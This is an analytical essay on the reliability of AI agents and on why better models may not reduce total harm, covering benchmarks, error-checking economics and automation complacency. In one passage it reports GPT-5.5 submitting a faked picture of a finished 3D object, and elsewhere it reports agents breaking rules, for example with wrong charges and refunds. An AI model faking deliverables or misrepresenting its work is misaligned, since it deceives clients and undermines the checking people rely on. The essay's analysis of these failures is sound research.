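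Sensitivity to rewording is simpler to measure. The researchers divide an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", by its accuracy on the originals. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the best overall reliability scores 0.84, so for every 100 tasks it completes with the original wording, it would complete about 84 after rewording. The drops were larger on the GAIA benchmark, where a slightly different reading of the task can lead to a completely different web search. GPT-4o wrote the reworded instructions, and if some of them changed the task, the agents are less sensitive to wording than they appear.

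Agents also had trouble telling which of their own results were wrong. Newer models estimate their overall success rate better, but that doesn't help a user decide which result to check. The most accurate agent on the tracker gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The best agent on this measure reached 75%.

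### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

An agent that always fails (p = 0) also gets a perfect consistency score of 1 under the formula, and this affects the tracker's results. The least accurate of the 15 agents completed 16.7% of its tasks but ranked fifth for consistency, while an agent that completed 50.3% ranked last. A weak agent's consistency score can therefore fall as the agent improves, even though its users are better off.

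The accuracy and reliability scales also leave different amounts of room to rise.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 67% | 99% |

Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and was already at 0.92 for the weakest agent, so it had little room to improve. Between these two agents, the failure rate fell by 76% (from 83.3% to 20.0%), and the gap between the reliability score and a perfect score fell by 52% (from 0.31 to 0.15). Reliability still improved less than accuracy by this measure, but the difference is much smaller than the raw gains of 63 percentage points in accuracy and 0.16 in reliability suggest.

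Rabanser and colleagues report the last row of the table separately from the reliability score because averaging could hide rare but severe harm. This row comes closer to measuring harm than the others, and it improved greatly. The weakest agent broke a rule in about a third of its tasks, and the most accurate one did so in about 1%. A language model judged the violations, so the exact figures are uncertain. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

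In *New Paper*, their article about an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they could be wrong. People might tolerate unpredictable errors if an agent were right 99% of the time. The researchers think unsupervised high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that. They also note that slower progress isn't necessarily slow, since reliability would be perfect within three years if it kept rising in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

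The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so its results don't show whether the models released since then reduce the harm. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

### Harder projects and easier questions

Agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, rose sharply between 2025 and 2026. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable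 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026.

Some of the earlier progress came from the set-up around the model. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes how Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July. A second agent inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. The gain is still real, because customers can pay for extra checking too.

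At a success rate of 41.3%, nearly three-fifths of the projects still fall short. When the rate was 2.5%, a client could assume that the work was unusable and hire a person, but now the client has good reason to try the agent and has to check each result. Some failures are hard to spot. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of the finished object, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

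Models can also do worse on one employer's tasks than general tests suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The top five averaged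 86%.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on one try and 92.4% when all 16 answers had to be right. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 70% (0.978^16). The actual figure was higher because the model tended to miss the same few questions every time. That makes it consistent in Princeton's sense, and a user who knew which questions it missed could avoid them. But asking it the same question again would seldom expose a mistake, because the second answer would usually be wrong too.

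These results are more encouraging about recent progress than Princeton's. From Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the single-try error rate roughly halved, from 14.3% to 6.6%, as did the share of groups with at least one failure in 16 tries, from 50.3% to 26.3%. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, single-try errors fell by about a third, and the share of groups with at least one failure fell by more than half. In these two model families, consistency has kept pace with accuracy, at least on easy questions.

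The scores don't show how often models err in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. People also make mistakes on these questions. The four human testers worked without tools and didn't have to get 16 answers right in a row. They answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136.

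People and models tend to fail on different questions. The models made most of their errors on pictures, where people did best, while people had more trouble with logical deduction. Someone who looks at the picture could therefore catch many of the model's mistakes. But about 40% of the failures the researchers examined were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, and a reader who doesn't count the objects has no reason to doubt such an answer.

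### Calculating the total harm

None of these tests measures harm directly. A simple formula shows what else would have to be known:

expected harm = tasks × error rate × share of errors undetected × cost per error

Suppose a company gives an AI system 1,000 tasks. The system makes an error in 10% of them, and staff miss 20% of the errors. A better model then cuts the error rate to 4%, so the company uses it for 5,000 tasks. The next table shows what happens if staff check as well as before and what happens if they become less careful. The numbers are invented.

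| | Old model | Better model, same checking | Better model, weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Share undetected | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Undetected errors | 20 | 40 | 100 |

If each error does the same amount of harm, total harm doubles in one case and rises fivefold in the other, even though the model makes 60% fewer errors per task.

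The break-even growth in use is the point at which the total stays the same. To find it, divide the old rate of undetected errors per task by the new one:

break-even growth = (old error rate × old share undetected) / (new error rate × new share undetected)

With the same checking, the result is (10% × 20%) / (4% × 20%) = 2.5, so the company could go from 1,000 tasks to 2,500 before total harm increased. With weaker checking, the result is (10% × 20%) / (4% × 50%) = 1, so undetected errors would stay at 2% of tasks despite the better model, and any growth in use would add to the harm.

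Google's Gemini app gained about 350 million monthly users in a year to pass 1 billion, growing by a factor of about 1.5. If each user gave it as many tasks as before, undetected errors per task would have had to fall by 35% to keep the total number of undetected errors constant. The number of tasks is unknown, but people who find a model more useful probably give it more of them, and employers' targets for AI use also add tasks.

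Each error can also do more harm as models improve, because people give better models more important work. Few clients would have trusted an agent with a $200 design project when it succeeded on only one in 40. If clients trust a more capable agent with such projects, its failures can waste more of their time and money.

The formula can mislead when applied only to averages. Suppose ten errors would cost $10 each and another ten $1,000 each, and staff catch half of the 20. The averages give a remaining harm of $5,050, but the actual figure is $10,000 if staff catch only the $10 errors and $100 if they catch only the $1,000 errors. It is safer to calculate the harm for each type of error separately and add up the results. For rare disasters, such as a deleted customer database, the error rate is usually too uncertain to give a reliable total.

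### When checking stops paying

A user can sensibly stop checking an AI system's work and still make things worse overall. Suppose each check costs $5 of her time and catches 80% of errors, and each undetected error costs her $100. If the system makes an error in a fraction e of tasks, checking saves her an average of e × 0.8 × $100, or $80e, per task. This exceeds the $5 cost of checking only if e is above 6.25%.

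Now suppose each undetected error also costs other people $200. A wrong entry in a patient's record, for example, may waste some of the clinic's time but harm the patient much more. The user checks the AI's work when the error rate is 8% but stops checking when it falls to 5%. The table gives the average cost per task, including the cost of checking.

| Error rate and checking | Cost to the user | Cost to others | Total |
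|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, every task checked | $6.60 | $3.20 | $9.80 |
| 5%, nothing checked | $5.00 | $10.00 | $15.00 |
| 5%, every task checked | $6.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| 3%, nothing checked | $3.00 | $6.00 | $9.00 |

The better model saves the user $1.60 per task but costs other people another $6.80, so the total cost rises from $9.80 to $15. If she had kept checking, the total would have fallen to $8.

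The harm eventually falls as the model improves, and once the error rate is below about 3.3%, the total cost without checks is lower than the original $9.80. When everyone's costs are counted, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of about 2.1% (5 / 240), because each undetected error costs $300 in all. The danger in this example lies at error rates between 2.1% and 6.25%, where the user has no financial reason to check even though checking would lower the total cost.

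One remedy is to make the user pay for the harm to others. If she had to compensate them in full, she would keep checking until the error rate fell to 2.1%. Fines on lawyers for false citations also encourage checking, but only if someone finds the error. If others discover half of the errors she misses and she pays compensation only for those, each missed error costs her $200 on average, and she stops checking when the error rate falls to 3.1%.

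An agent that marks the tasks it is likely to have got wrong would help even without such a rule. Suppose it makes errors in five of 100 tasks and marks ten tasks, including four of those five. The error rate among the marked tasks is 40%, so checking them saves the user money. Ten checks cost her $50 and catch an average of 3.2 errors. The cost per task falls to $2.30 for her and $5.90 in total, less than if she had checked everything. This is why the weak link between confidence and correctness in the Princeton results matters. If an agent's marking is little better than random, the error rate among the marked tasks stays close to 5%, and checking them costs the user more than it saves.

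The calculation assumes that the user knows the error rate. People who get no feedback often have no good estimate of it, and a short run of good results could lead them to stop checking too early.

### Whether better AI makes people less careful

Dell'Acqua (2022) tested this possibility in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each evaluated 44 résumés with help from AI. Recruiters given a higher-quality AI put in less effort, spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically than those given a lower-quality one. They also judged the applications less accurately, and more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference in accuracy.

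Decisions can improve even when people check a better AI less carefully. If an AI errs in 20% of cases and a careful person corrects 60% of its errors, 8% of the final decisions are wrong. If a better AI errs in 10% of cases, a person who corrects only 30% of its errors ends up with 7% wrong, and one who corrects only 10% ends up with 9% wrong. The better AI makes decisions worse only if people's attention falls enough to outweigh its improvement, as apparently happened among the recruiters.

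The experiment was an early test involving advice on a narrow task, so it can't show how strong the effect is with current agents. Later experiments by Jones and colleagues support part of the explanation, because participants who knew that an assistant had been right so far followed it when it first made an error more often than those without feedback. But those experiments compared different track records and didn't test whether a better assistant leads to worse decisions overall.

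However, people can still do better with automated help than without it. In Skitka's flight simulation, students with a monitoring aid scored higher overall than those without one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians with AI did better than those using conventional resources, whereas an earlier trial of GPT-4 found no clear difference. The trials differed in more than the model, so better AI may not fully explain the improvement. Still, they show that doctors can benefit from AI even if they sometimes follow its mistakes.

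A stronger test would give similar workers either an older or a newer model for several months and count the errors that remain in their finished work. It would also need to record how many tasks each group took on, because a group that made fewer errors per task could still make more in total.

### The case for wider use

A growing number of AI errors doesn't prove that people are worse off, because the formula leaves out the benefits. Suppose each task in the company example is worth $20 and each undetected error costs $300. With the old model, the company's 1,000 tasks bring in $20,000 and cause $6,000 of harm, a net gain of $14,000. With the better model and weaker checking, the tasks bring in $100,000 and cause $30,000 of harm, a net gain of $70,000. On these figures the company shouldn't go back to the old model. It might still owe something to the people who bear the $30,000 of harm,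 since they may not be the ones who benefit.

People also make mistakes when they do the work themselves. Suppose staff used to do the company's other 4,000 tasks by hand and left undetected errors in 3% of them. Before the better model, there were 140 undetected errors, 20 from AI and 120 from people. Afterwards there are 100, all from AI, so the total has fallen by more than a quarter even though AI errors have risen fivefold.

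Whether more capable models reduce the harm depends on how often people err at the same work, which studies of AI errors often don't measure. In American court filings, about 6% of citations were defective even before chatbots. But if people use AI for extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, its errors don't replace human ones, and all the harm is new. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot about a rash she would otherwise have ignored, though she may also learn something useful.

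Automated checks could reduce the harm further because they are cheap and don't get tired. If a check in the earlier example cost 50 cents instead of $5 and caught the same share of errors, running it would save the user money on average at any error rate above 0.63%. Claude Code's automatic check stopped far more of the plainly dangerous commands than human testers did, which shows that software can catch some errors better than people can.

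It did much worse when the danger depended on what the user had meant, and judging a finished project is even harder. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety, which runs the Remote Labor Index with the company Scale AI, tried to replace the index's human judges with AI ones. The AI judges ranked the agents in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three. A client who relied on them would have accepted nearly two faulty projects, if not more, for every good one.
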